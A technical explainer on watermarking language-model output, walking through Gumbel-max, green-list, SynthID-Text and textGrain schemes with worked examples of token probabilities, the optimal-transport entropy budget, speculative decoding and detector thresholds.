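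The detector knows neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities. A reader of Aaronson's post *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* asked how the scheme could work if someone publishes an answer without its prompt and opening lines. Aaronson replied that this was the main technical problem the scheme solved. The probabilities affect which token is chosen, but R depends only on the key, the window and the token, so the detector can compute it from the text.

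The same discussion covered an objection from technology blogger John Gruber, who could not see how word choice could carry a detectable signal without affecting the meaning. Aaronson replied that an unmarked answer was already one random draw from a huge number of possible answers, most of them about equally good. The generator has to draw one anyway, and the watermark only changes where the random numbers come from. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson says the scheme changes how the generator uses the model's probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. The proof shows that he is right for a single answer, and Gruber's objection applies better to the green list.

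Gumbel-max has a different problem. It can give the same answer every time someone asks the same question. It is "distortion-free" only on average over all keys, but a provider may use one key for months. With a fixed key, nothing in the procedure is random. The same prompt gives the same probabilities and the same window gives the same values of R, so the procedure picks the same token. That token becomes part of the next window, and the whole answer repeats word for word. Thirty students who paste in the same assignment under identical settings all get the same essay.

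A provider could keep several keys and pick one at random for each answer. Kirchenbauer and colleagues propose this for the green list, to make the lists harder to work out. Under Gumbel-max it would also restore some variety, but each prompt could produce only as many different answers as there are keys. The detector then has to try every key, and each try adds to the chance that unwatermarked text will match. With 20 keys, keeping the overall false positive rate to 1 per cent requires a rate of 0.05 per cent for each test.

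### SynthID-Text's tournament

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's method, SynthID-Text. It draws candidates from the model by ordinary random sampling, then uses the key to choose among them in a knockout tournament.

For each layer of the tournament, the key and the context window give every token a value of 0 or 1, as if by a coin toss. Three layers need eight candidates. For the holiday sentence, the values might be these:

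| Token | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cottage | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cabin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| house | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| boat | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the eight draws are cottage, cabin, cottage, house, cabin, cottage, boat and cabin. Likely words can appear several times, which is how the model's probabilities affect the tournament. The generator pairs the candidates at random, and the one with the higher value for that layer advances from each pair. A coin toss decides ties.

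If the pairs follow the order above, in the first layer "cabin" beats "cottage", "house" beats "cottage", "cabin" beats "cottage" again, and "cabin" beats "boat". In the second layer, "house" beats "cabin", and the other pair is "cabin" against "cabin", so "cabin" advances. In the final, "cabin" beats "house", and the generator writes "cabin".

The simplest detector looks up each token's value in every layer and averages these values over the passage. "Cabin" has the values 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. Unmarked text should average 0.5.

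Dathathri and colleagues prove that the tournament is distortion-free when each match has exactly two competitors. If the tokens with a value of 1 in a given layer have a combined probability of q, the layer multiplies the probability of each of them by 2 − q, and that of every other token by 1 − q. In layer 1 of the example, q is 0.5, so "cabin" rises from 30 per cent to 45 and "house" from 20 to 30, while "cottage" falls from 40 to 20 and "boat" from 10 to 5. Another key is just as likely to produce the opposite coin tosses, which would raise "cottage" to 60 per cent and "boat" to 15, and lower "cabin" to 15 and "house" to 10. For each word, the average of the two outcomes is the probability the model specified, and the same is true of every pattern of coin tosses and its opposite.

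Using three or more competitors in a match strengthens the signal but distorts the probabilities. DeepMind offers this option for cases where detection matters more than quality.

The experiments in the paper generally used 30 layers. A literal tournament of that size would need more than a billion candidates for every token, but software can apply each layer's effect directly to the list of probabilities, as in the calculation above. On a model with about seven billion parameters, this increased the time per token by 0.57 per cent, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds. Gumbel-max added 0.26 per cent and the green list added 0.28 per cent.

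DeepMind also tested the watermark on the public by sending a random share of real queries to a watermarked version of its Gemini chatbot and comparing users' ratings across about 20 million answers. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01 per cent and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02 per cent. Both differences favoured the watermarked version but were well within what chance would produce. In a smaller controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

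This is good evidence that a distortion-free watermark does not make an answer worse, but it is little evidence about variety, because people who rate one answer at a time cannot notice that the next one would have been much the same. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their configuration makes answers to the same prompt less varied. Each layer uses up some of the entropy, so later layers add less and less signal, and the probability concentrates on one token. After the three layers in the example, "cabin" has a probability of 39 per cent and the other words still have a good chance, but after 30 layers much less choice would remain.

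In DeepMind's tests, tournament sampling kept more variety than Gumbel-max at the same detection rate. It also let the detector find more of the marked texts when entropy was low, while the two methods had similar detection rates when entropy was high.

### When the same context window comes back

All three schemes compute their values from the last few tokens, and the same few tokens often recur in a text. A travel story might contain "we rented a" in its opening and again near the end. Each time, the key gives the possible next words the same values, so the scheme favours the same choice.

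This is why researchers distinguish between grades of distortion-freeness. A scheme is *single-token distortion-free* if, averaged over all keys, each token has the probability the model gave it at that point. It is *whole-sequence distortion-free* ("single-sequence" in the technical papers) if the same is true of the entire answer. Suppose "we rented a" appears twice, and both times the model gives "cabin" and "cottage" a 50 per cent chance each. Ordinary sampling would produce two different words half the time, but Gumbel-max with a repeated window always produces the same word twice. Each word still has a 50 per cent chance at both places, so the scheme passes the single-token test, but the answer as a whole no longer follows the model's probabilities. In bad cases, the repeated bias can push the text into a loop.

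Repeats are common enough to matter. *TextSeal2* reports that in long reasoning texts of up to 2,048 tokens, 16 per cent of positions repeated an earlier three-token window when the model answered everyday questions, and 34 per cent did when it worked on programming problems.

The usual remedy is *repeated context masking*. The generator keeps a list of the windows it has already used, and when one recurs, it draws the next token with ordinary random numbers. This makes the answer whole-sequence distortion-free but leaves some tokens unmarked.

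DeepMind mostly cleared the list after each answer. The same windows therefore bias a second answer to the same prompt in the same way, so masking does not restore variety between answers. Keeping the list for longer would protect variety across a series of answers, but it takes more computing and leaves more tokens unmarked.

AutoMark, a more recent watermark that *TextSeal2* describes, avoids some of that loss. It treats Gumbel-max as a race in which each token runs a distance of −ln R at a speed equal to its probability, and the first to finish is written. When the same window recurs, the losers continue from where they stopped and the previous winner gets a new random distance. The remaining distances are statistically equivalent to new ones, but they still depend on the detector's key. Compared with masking, this raised detection by 3.8 percentage points on everyday questions at 256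 tokens and by 7.6 points on programming problems at 512.

Repetition can also make the detector mistake human writing for watermarked text. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a newspaper profile that uses the full name thirty times contains thirty green tokens because of one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each combination of window and token only once, and *TextSeal2* does the same.

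A wider window would repeat less often and be harder to reverse-engineer. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that mapping all the lists by brute force would require submitting a number of tokens equal to the vocabulary size raised to the power of the window's width plus one. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens for a window of one and 125 trillion for a window of two. But with a wider window, each changed word spoils the values at more of the positions after it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a window of two or three tokens for the basic scheme, and DeepMind used four in its experiments.

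### The trade-off between signal and variety

*Output diversity* is how much the answers to the same prompt differ while the key stays fixed. It is the randomness that the key does not determine. If the key fully determines each token, the link between the text and the key is as strong as it can be, but the answer never changes. Answers vary as much as the model allows only when the key has no influence, and then there is no watermark to detect.

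In the holiday sentence, the model's choice of the next word has 1.85 bits of entropy. The Gumbel-max scheme leaves none of it once the key is known, while the green list in the example above leaves 1.48 bits and the three-layer tournament leaves 1.74. The green list thus keeps much of the variety but distorts the probabilities. The tournament avoids this distortion, but each layer that strengthens its signal also reduces variety.

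*TextSeal2* proves that any distortion-free watermark of this kind yields less evidence per token than the entropy its key removes. One bit of evidence doubles the odds that a text carries the mark.

Gumbel-max illustrates how far below the limit a real scheme can fall. When two tokens are equally likely, its key removes the full bit of entropy, but the winning token's value supplies only about 0.28 bits of evidence on average, so multiplying the odds by a hundred would take around 24 such choices. With ten equally likely tokens, the key removes 3.3 bits and the detector recovers about 2.0, so three or four choices would be enough. Open-ended prose therefore provides more evidence per bit of entropy removed than text with few alternatives.

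A provider therefore has to decide how much variety to give up, and the older schemes let it control that only indirectly. It can choose a bonus of 2 or a tournament of 30 layers, but the share of a token's entropy that the key removes also depends on the model's probabilities, so it changes from one token to the next.

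## How textGrain chooses words

textGrain replaces that indirect control with a single setting. Whoever runs the generator picks a number β between 0 and 1, the *entropy budget*, and the key may then remove at most that fraction of each token's entropy, averaged over all keys. At β = 0 the text carries no watermark. A larger β strengthens the signal at the expense of variety.

The statistician Weijie Su, the technical report's corresponding author, already knew the trade-off from his work on detection. He had spent several years studying how best to detect OpenAI's earlier Gumbel-max scheme, according to *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart). In May 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI on academic leave.

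### A choice between "warm" and "cold"

*AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) describes a simple example that Xiang Li, the report's first author, gave in an interview with *China Science Daily*. A sentence about today's weather can end in "warm" or "cold", and the model gives each word a 50 per cent chance. Half of all keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 per cent, and the other half lower it to 30 per cent. The average over all keys is still 50 per cent, so the scheme is distortion-free, although the choice is less random under any one key.

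The entropy formula puts a number on the loss. An even choice between two words has 1 bit of entropy, and a 70/30 choice has

−0.7 · log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 · log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

The key has therefore removed about 0.12 bits, or 12 per cent, and the generator needs a β of about 0.12 to produce this lean. Other budgets give other splits:

| β | Favoured word | Other word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
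| 0.03 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.12 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 79% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 11% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

The first few per cent of entropy removed add the most signal. Raising the favoured word's probability from 50 to 60 per cent removes 3 per cent of the entropy, and the next ten points remove another 9. *TextSeal2*, from Meta, shows that for weak watermarks in general, the best possible signal per token grows with the square root of the entropy the key removes. A detector's confidence also grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so halving an already small entropy reduction means the detector needs roughly twice as much text.

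Even a large budget leaves plenty of variety in a long answer. If a 200-token answer averages one bit of entropy per token, it has 200 bits in total. With β at 0.5, about 100 bits or more remain, enough for about 10³⁰ equally likely answers, whereas Gumbel-max leaves only one. Thirty students who paste the same assignment into ChatGPT might still get essays with the same first word, because they all start from the same prompt and context window. But the remaining randomness will soon make the essays differ. Their context windows will then differ too, so the key will influence the word choices in each essay differently. A one-word reply ends before this can happen, so it will repeat much more often.

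### One token, step by step

In practice, the model chooses among many words with unequal probabilities. The technical report illustrates the full procedure with a text that begins "The morning was", and 机器之心 reproduces its numbers. The model gives "warm" a probability of 30 per cent, "cold" 25, "mild" 15, and "calm", "sunny" and "bright" 10 each.

1. The generator combines the key with the context window and uses the result to divide the vocabulary at random into B *blocks*. The example has three. "Warm" and "calm" form a block with a total probability of 40 per cent, "cold" and "sunny" one with 35, and "mild" and "bright" one with 25.
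2. From the same key and window, the generator fills a table with Gumbel random numbers, the bell-like kind that give Gumbel-max its name. The table has a row for each block and m columns.
3. For every column, the generator works out a separate set of odds for the blocks. A high number in the table tends to raise that block's odds in that column. The budget β limits how far the odds may move.
4. The key picks one of the columns. In the example, this column gives the three blocks odds of 4, 69 and 27 per cent.
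5. The generator draws a block at those odds, then a word from within the block, in proportion to the model's own probabilities. Both draws use fresh random numbers that have nothing to do with the key. In the example, the result is "cold".

The odds of all six words under this column follow from the last two steps:

| Word | Model's probability | Probability under this column |
|---|---|---|
| warm | 30% | 3% |
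| cold | 25% | 49% |
| mild | 15% | 16% |
| calm | 10% | 1% |
| sunny | 10% | 20% |
| bright | 10% | 11% |

The watermark moves probability between blocks but doesn't change the relative odds of words within a block, so "cold" is still two and a half times as likely as "sunny."

The key selects the column, according to 机器之心 and *TextSeal2*. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* describes the column as a uniform random draw, but gives the detector access to the result, which is possible only if the detector can recompute it. The two descriptions agree, since a column chosen by a secret key looks random to anyone without the key. If the generator also picked the column with fresh randomness, there would be no watermark, because the generator sets the odds so that each block's probability, averaged over all m columns, is exactly what the model gave it.

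The same averaging makes textGrain distortion-free. Over many keys, each column comes up equally often, so every block and every word in it keeps its probability on average.

Using blocks limits the key's influence on word choice, though the example exaggerates the effect. The six words have 2.43 bits of entropy, but the choice among the three blocks accounts for only 1.56. The key has no influence on the remaining 0.87 bits, so it can remove at most 64 per cent of the entropy here, whatever the budget. A real system would use many more blocks. If it assigned words at random to 256 blocks, two given words would have only a 1 in 256 chance of sharing one.

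### The optimisation problem

Step 3 uses *optimal transport*, which Li describes in the interview as a mathematical method for allocating resources. In the textbook case, factories have fixed supplies, shops have fixed needs, and a plan sets how much to ship from each factory to each shop. In textGrain, each block is a factory whose supply is its probability, and each column is a shop that needs an equal share of the total probability.

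The generator looks for the shipping plan π that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ_b Σ_j π(b, j) · G(b, j)

Here π(b, j) is the amount of probability that block b sends to column j, and G(b, j) is the Gumbel number in that cell of the table, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The plan earns more by sending probability to cells with high numbers. (The technical report treats the numbers as costs to keep low, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.)

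The plan must meet three conditions:

- Σ_j π(b, j) = P_b for every block, where P_b is the block's total probability under the model. This keeps the watermark distortion-free.
- Σ_b π(b, j) = 1/m for every column, so that the columns are equally likely.
- Σ_b Σ_j π(b, j) · log₂[π(b, j) / (P_b/m)] ≤ β · H(P), where H(P) is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution.

The third condition is the entropy budget. If the blocks were independent of the columns, each cell would hold P_b/m, and the left-hand side, known as the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, would be zero. It grows as the plan moves away from independence. According to 机器之心, the technical report's central observation is that this divergence equals the average entropy that sampling loses once the key is fixed. In Li's example with two columns, the four cells hold 0.35, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.35 instead of 0.25 each, and the divergence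 is 0.12 bits, the same figure as before.

Once the generator has the plan and the key has picked column J, the probability of writing token w is

Q(w) = m · π(g(w), J) · p_w / P_g(w)

where g(w) is the block that contains w, p_w is the model's probability for w, and P_g(w) is the total probability of that block. The first part, m · π(g(w), J), is the block's odds in the chosen column. For "cold" in the weather example it is 0.69. The second part is the word's share of its block, 0.25/0.35, and the product is 0.49.

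According to 机器之心, the technical report stresses that the budget holds only on average. A particular key can remove more or less than β at a particular position. If a model gives a word a 90 per cent probability, one column might raise that to 97 per cent, while another might lower it to 83 per cent, leaving the choice more open than it was without a watermark.

Other kinds of numbers would also work in the table, but Gumbel numbers connect textGrain to OpenAI's earlier scheme, Gumbel-max. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025), which describes two optimal-transport watermarks that textGrain builds on, proves that transport with Gumbel numbers reproduces Gumbel-max. So if every token had its own block, the table had very many columns and the budget set no limit, textGrain would become Gumbel-max. The budget lets OpenAI choose any point between Gumbel-max and ordinary sampling.

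### How the generator finds the plan

No simple formula gives the best plan for a whole table, so the generator approaches it by repeated correction, in a procedure known as *Sinkhorn iteration*. Li's two words and two columns are enough to follow it. Suppose the key and window produce this table:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| warm | 0.72 | −0.49 |
| cold | −0.95 | 0.07 |

Sending "warm" to column 1 and "cold" to column 2 scores 0.72 + 0.07 = 0.79. The opposite pairing scores −0.49 − 0.95 = −1.44, so the plan should put more weight on the first.

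The generator gives each cell a starting value of (P_b/m) · e^(G/λ), where λ sets how strongly the table counts. A large λ makes the cells nearly equal, and a small one exaggerates the differences between them. With λ at about 1.3, the cell for "warm" in column 1 starts at 0.432. But the row for "warm" then adds up to 0.60, and it should add up to 0.5. The generator rescales each row to its correct total, which puts the columns slightly off, then rescales the columns, which disturbs the rows again by a smaller amount, and so on:

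| Cell | Start | After rescaling rows | After rescaling columns | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm, column 1 | 0.432 | 0.357 | 0.347 | 0.35 |
| warm, column 2 | 0.172 | 0.143 | 0.147 | 0.15 |
| cold, column 1 | 0.122 | 0.158 | 0.153 | 0.15 |
| cold, column 2 | 0.264 | 0.342 | 0.353 | 0.35 |

One round of both corrections brings every cell to within 0.003 of its final value. Column 1 now gives "warm" 0.35 out of 0.5, or 70 per cent, and column 2 gives it 30 per cent. Half of all keys pick the first column and half pick the second, as in Li's example.

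The budget fixes the entropy loss rather than λ, so the generator adjusts λ until the loss is close to β times the token's entropy. For a budget of 0.5 in this example, λ would have to fall to about 0.53, and the odds would become 89 to 11.

The settings OpenAI uses in ChatGPT are unclear. According to *TextSeal2*, the technical report specifies neither the number of blocks nor the number of columns. *TextSeal2* rebuilt textGrain from the report's description with 256 of each and tried budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Li said in the interview that the method works in principle for any language, because it changes only how the software draws words, not how the model is trained. But settings tuned on English would not suit Chinese, whose vocabulary and statistics are quite different, and the budget would need adjusting. The same could apply, to a lesser degree, to the European languages in which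 ChatGPT will soon have to write watermarked text.

### When one word dominates

The entropy budget is a fraction of the model's entropy, so it is close to zero when the model has almost no choice of next word. After "Barack", where "Obama" has a 99 per cent probability, a β of 0.5 lets the key remove only 0.04 bits.

Having only two columns also limits the watermark, because each must receive half of the total probability. The alternative to "Obama" has a probability of just 1 per cent, so even if all of it went to one column, the alternative would have a 2 per cent chance there and none in the other. The generator will almost certainly write "Obama" whichever column it uses, so the word gives the detector almost no evidence.

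More columns help up to a point. With 256, each holds about 0.4 per cent of the probability, so without the budget the alternative could fill two columns and part of a third. If the key picked one of the two full columns, the generator would be certain to write the unlikely word, which would be a strong clue. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* proves that, under a generous budget, extra columns strengthen the signal until their number reaches roughly one divided by the chance of any word other than the favourite. For "Obama" that is about 100 columns. Further columns would make the calculation longer for little gain.

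According to the paper, textGrain's signal fades faster than Gumbel-max's as the model becomes more certain, if the number of columns is fixed. textGrain's signal falls in proportion to the probability that the next word isn't the most likely one, while Gumbel-max's falls in proportion to the entropy, which shrinks more slowly. When the model goes from 90 to 99 per cent sure of a word, textGrain's signal falls by a factor of about ten and Gumbel-max's by a factor of about six.

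textGrain's weakness comes from squeezing the choice into a few columns, not from its budget, a deliberate limit on the key's influence that Gumbel-max lacks. The paper shows this with a toy scheme that mixes the Gumbel-max choice with an ordinary random draw, in proportions that remove just as much entropy as textGrain does. The toy scheme is also distortion-free, and it remains detectable in a case where textGrain does not. A different design could therefore keep the budget without the weakness. These results apply as texts grow very long and choices very rare, so they don't give the size of the loss in a typical ChatGPT answer.

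### The cost in time

Running optimal transport over a whole vocabulary for every token would be too slow. The open model on which Meta's researchers timed textGrain has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, so a table with one row per token and 256 columns would have almost 64 million cells. A table with one row for each of 256 blocks has 65,536 cells, nearly a thousand times fewer, and the number of operations in each Sinkhorn round is proportional to the number of cells.

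Preparing the blocks and the table adds no delay. They depend only on the key and the last few tokens, so the generator can prepare them while the model is still calculating its probabilities. The Sinkhorn rounds need those probabilities, and the model can't start on the next token until the current one is known, so the rounds do add a delay. *TextSeal2* points out that better software can shorten this delay but can't remove it. In Meta's version it was usually a few milliseconds per token, on top of about 50 for the model. OpenAI's code may well be faster.

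### Speculative decoding

Providers often speed up generation with *speculative decoding*. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. This is faster than generating tokens one at a time with the large model, provided the large model accepts enough of the drafted tokens.

The basic check ensures that the final text follows the large model's probabilities exactly. If the small model gave a drafted word probability q and the large model gives it p, the software keeps the word with probability p/q, or always if p is at least as large as q. Suppose the small model gives "cold" 40 per cent and the large model gives it 25. The small model drafts "cold" too often, so the software keeps it only 62.5 per cent of the time, which brings its 40 per cent down to 25. After a rejection, the software draws a replacement from the words to which the small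 model gave too low a probability.

A watermark complicates this, because the replacement comes from a different distribution than the draft. Reusing the same key values for the replacement would distort the text, because the draft was chosen using those values and they are no longer random.

The technical report's solution is to watermark both models. The generator applies the same key to the small model's probabilities and to the large model's, then runs the usual check using the two watermarked distributions. The finished text follows the large model's watermarked probabilities, and every token carries the same key's signal.

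The drawback is that the two models agree less often. Suppose both give "mild" 15 per cent, so there is no gap between them without a watermark. The generator solves the transport problem separately for each model, and their other probabilities differ, so the same key can move "mild" by different amounts. Under one key the large model might end up at 20 per cent and the small one at 16, and under another the large model might end up at 10 and the small one at 14. Both still average 15, but they now differ by four points under either key, and gaps lead to rejected drafts. *TextSeal2* proves that checking the watermarked distributions can never raise the acceptance rate of a single draft, and lowers it whenever the large model gives some word a higher probability than the small one under some keys and a lower probability under others.

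With eight drafts per round, the report's procedure produced an average of 2.61 tokens per round, about 5 per cent fewer than the 2.74 produced by unmarked generation. The loss was about 3 per cent with four drafts and about 6 per cent with sixteen.

A provider could avoid the loss of speed by checking the original probabilities and using a second key for replacements. Meta's researchers tried this with textGrain. It kept the full speed, but the last token of each round makes up over a third of the text, and most of those tokens then carried the second key's signal. The detector can't determine which key produced which token, so it has to combine the scores from both. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent and with equally varied answers, it detected 67 per cent of 200-token answers, compared with 84 per cent with the report's own procedure and 89 per cent without speculative decoding.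 The better detection seems worth five per cent fewer tokens per round, though a company that serves hundreds of millions of people would notice the extra computing.

### Does the watermark make answers worse?

OpenAI compared its frontier model Astra with and without the watermark on several established benchmarks and found no practically meaningful loss of performance, according to 樊.

That is the expected result for a distortion-free watermark. The comparison is still useful because it tests the actual software. A programming error could distort the odds, as could values from the key that were not random enough. A single key could also, in principle, push the model towards bad answers. OpenAI's result makes it unlikely that any of these problems had a large effect.

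Meta's researchers got similar results with their own version of textGrain. They had a small open model answer 100 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 16 times each. The model got 71.1 per cent right without a watermark and 69.7 per cent with textGrain under the report's procedure for speculative decoding. Chance could explain the difference, but a test of this size could miss a real loss of about a point.

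Benchmarks are a less demanding test of a watermark's effect on prose. Many of them score only whether the final answer is right, and a watermark has the least influence on tokens that have to be right. A mathematics score would not show whether watermarked essays were slightly clumsier. A comparison like DeepMind's, in which Gemini users rated marked and unmarked answers, would be better evidence of how the text reads.

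An average score also hides any loss of variety. If a model solves a problem 30 per cent of the time, a programmer who asks for ten independent answers and keeps the best will get a right one 97 per cent of the time. Under Gumbel-max with a fixed key, all ten answers would be identical, so the chance would stay at 30 per cent. A benchmark that scored one answer per problem would give the same result in both cases.

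textGrain should come much closer to the independent answers, and the AIME test supports this. The researchers measured how much the 16 answers to each problem overlapped in wording, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was 44.8 without a watermark and 46.8 with textGrain, even at a budget that lets the key remove half of each token's entropy. These were long answers, however, with plenty of places to diverge. Someone who asks ChatGPT for ten company names, one at a time in separate chats, is more likely to notice that the same few keep coming back.

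## How the detector tests a passage

Like the detectors for earlier watermarks, textGrain's rebuilds the generator's random numbers from the key and the text. The test has five steps:

1. The detector cuts the passage into tokens with the model's tokenizer.
2. At each position, it combines the key with the context window. This gives it the same blocks, the same table of Gumbel numbers and the same column that the generator used.
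3. It finds the block that contains the next token in the text and reads the number where that block's row meets the column.
4. It converts this number into a value Y between 0 and 1.
5. It gives the token a score of −ln(1 − Y), adds up the scores and compares the total with a threshold.

### From a word to a score

Y is the share of all Gumbel numbers that are lower than the one in the cell. If z is the number before rescaling, Y = e^(−e^(−z)). In the earlier choice between "warm" and "cold", the four cells of the table give these scores:

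| Cell | Number in the table | Y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm, column 1 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 1.61 |
| warm, column 2 | −0.49 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| cold, column 1 | −0.95 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| cold, column 2 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

If the key picks column 1, the watermarked generator writes "warm" 70 per cent of the time, so its average score is 1.18. Someone who writes without the key and chooses each word half the time averages 0.89. If the key picks column 2, the generator averages 0.77 and the other writer 0.67. Averaged over the two columns, the watermark adds about 0.2 points to this token's score, which is much smaller than the difference between a high-scoring word and a low-scoring one.

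A writer without the key chooses words independently of the table, so Y is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The score then follows the *exponential distribution*, with an average and standard deviation of 1, and exceeds any positive number s with probability e^(−s). About 5 per cent of the tokens in unmarked text score above 3, and about 1 per cent score above 4.6.

The logarithm gives extra weight to very high values. A Y of 0.9 scores 2.3, 0.99 scores 4.6, and 0.999 scores 6.9. Aaronson's detector for Gumbel-max uses the same formula. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* points out that the formula amounts to Fisher's combination test, a standard statistical method for combining many weak p-values into one. Each token's p-value is 1 − Y.

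### The threshold

The total of n independent exponential scores follows the *Gamma(n, 1) distribution*, which has an average of n and a standard deviation of √n. The designers can therefore calculate the threshold directly and don't need to estimate it from samples of human writing. For a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the thresholds are:

| Scored tokens | Total needed | Average score needed |
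|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31.8 | 1.59 |
| 50 | 67.9 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 124.7 | 1.25 |
| 200 | 234.4 | 1.17 |
| 400 | 448.0 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 1,075 | 1.08 |

The required excess over 1 halves when the text is four times as long, while the watermark's average contribution per token stays the same.

Suppose a watermarked text has an average score of 1.2 per token. At 200 tokens, the expected total is 240, barely above the threshold, and about two-thirds of passages will exceed it. At 400 tokens, the expected total is 480, well above the threshold of 448, and more than nine in ten passages will exceed it. At 20 tokens, fewer than one in ten will reach the threshold. According to Rijo, OpenAI measured detection rates for psychology passages of about 80 per cent at 200 tokens and 95 per cent at 400, which are close to what an average slightly above 1.2 would produce.

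Cutting the false positive rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the required average only slightly, from 1.17 to 1.23 at 200 tokens and from 1.12 to 1.16 at 400. But the text in the example averages only 1.2, so the detector would find about a third of the 200-token passages and three-quarters of the 400-token ones.

### Why each context window counts only once

The Gamma distribution is correct only if the scores are independent. Repeated context windows break this assumption, as they do with the green list, because the detector then counts the same coincidence several times.

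An unmarked passage of 200 tokens, such as a price list or a contract, might contain the same window and next word ten times. If the detector scored all ten, its false positive rate on such passages would be about 3 per cent instead of 1 per cent. A repeated phrase would raise the rate further, because several neighbouring positions repeat together.

OpenAI's implementation scores only the first occurrence of each window, according to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*. This is stricter than counting each combination of window and token once, as Meta's *TextSeal2* does. The difference matters because textGrain gives every word in a block the same value. If the window "we rented a" was followed by "cabin" the first time and "villa" the second, and both words were in the same block, Meta's rule would count that value twice.

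The detector can therefore score many fewer tokens than the passage contains. A 400-token answer with 60 repeated windows has at most 340 scores, and the detector has to use the threshold for 340 scores.

### Why the detector needs neither the prompt nor the model

Like the Gumbel-max detector, textGrain's detector doesn't need the prompt or the model's probabilities, because the block, the column and the number in the cell depend only on the key and the text.

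The detector also can't distinguish open word choices from nearly certain ones. It gives "Obama" after "Barack" the same weight as "warm" in "The weather today is warm". As Li explained in the interview with 樊, the watermark concerns only the statistical relation between the words and the key, and the detector doesn't account for the words' meaning or importance.

Near-certain tokens add noise but almost no signal. Suppose 100 of the 200 tokens in a passage are near-certain and have an average score of 1, while the other 100 average 1.4. The overall average is 1.2, and the ordinary test detects about two-thirds of such passages. A test that could leave out the near-certain tokens would detect about nine in ten, even though it would use half as many scores.

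Some detectors try to recover part of this loss. Meta's earlier watermark, TextSeal, has an option that uses a second language model to estimate how open each choice was and gives nearly forced words less weight. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral on 2 December 2026, describes a detector that also uses a weighted sum, with weights based on the tokens' probability. This detector found more of TextSeal's watermarked answers than Meta's own weighted detector did, so a better test can improve detection even after the text has been written.

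### Edited and predictable text

In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Swapnaneel Bhattacharyya and Soham Bonnerjee of the University of Pennsylvania study how much editing and predictability a watermark can survive before no test can find it. They model an edited text as a mixture of positions where the token still depends on the key and its score tends to be high, and positions where the score behaves as it would in unmarked text. The detector doesn't know which positions are which.

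The share of positions that keep their signal, ε, falls faster than the share of unchanged words. With a three-token context window, a position keeps its signal only if its own token and the three before it are all intact. Replacing one token in ten at random leaves the signal in about 66 per cent of positions (0.9 to the fourth power), and replacing one in four leaves it in 32 per cent. An average score of 1.2 would drop to about 1.13 in the first case and 1.06 in the second. The threshold for a 400-token passage is 1.12.

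The second quantity, Δ, measures how predictable the next word is. It is the combined probability of every word except the most likely one. If the most likely word has a probability of 90 per cent, Δ is 10 per cent.

For textGrain with a fixed number of columns and a fixed entropy budget, the combined signal grows in proportion to n · ε · Δ, while the random variation in the total grows with √n. Detection therefore becomes reliable in long texts only if √n · ε · Δ keeps growing. Gumbel-max instead requires √n · ε · √Δ to keep growing, which is easier to meet because the square root of a small fraction is larger than the fraction.

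If editing halves the surviving share, both watermarks need about four times as much text. If the text becomes ten times as predictable, so that Δ falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, Gumbel-max needs about ten times as much text and textGrain about a hundred times as much. (These are rates of growth and leave out constant factors.)

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee express this with two exponents. They let the surviving share shrink as n^(−p) and the uncertainty as n^(−q) while the text gets longer. A larger p means heavier editing, and a larger q means more predictable text. With p at 1/4, for example, about one position in ten survives in a text of 10,000 tokens. They prove that the boundary between detectable and undetectable text is

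p + q = 1/2 for textGrain, and 2p + q = 1 for Gumbel-max.

Below the boundary, some test can make both kinds of error as rare as one likes, given enough text. Above it, even the best test approaches a coin toss. For a text of 10,000 tokens, the two boundaries correspond to these surviving shares:

| Uncertainty of the next word | textGrain | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|
| high and constant (q = 0) | 1% | 1% |
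| 10% (q = 1/4) | 10% | 3% |
| 1% (q = 1/2) | 100% | 10% |

In heavily edited text, textGrain is at a disadvantage only when the original wording was also predictable, as in a proof or a list of official names, where there is little choice of words.

### The columns cause the loss

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee compare textGrain with the toy scheme described earlier, which removes exactly as much entropy, on unedited text whose uncertainty shrinks as n^(−2/3). In the limit, a test can detect the toy scheme perfectly, but no test can do better than guessing for textGrain. This shows that the columns cause the difference, not the entropy budget.

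At a million tokens, n^(−2/3) is 0.01 per cent, so only about 100 tokens in the text would not be the model's most probable choice. Under Gumbel-max, such an unlikely token usually appears because its key-derived value was extremely high. With one alternative at each position, about 163 tokens should have a Y above 0.9999, compared with about 100 in unmarked text. The count in unmarked text would normally vary by only about 10, so the excess is obvious.

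textGrain with two columns can't produce such a pattern. At each position, an unlikely word has only two numbers in the table, and the generator can do no more than choose the better column for it. The word's value will be rather high on average but seldom extreme. In total, the watermark would add at most about 100 points to a sum that ordinarily varies by 1,000.

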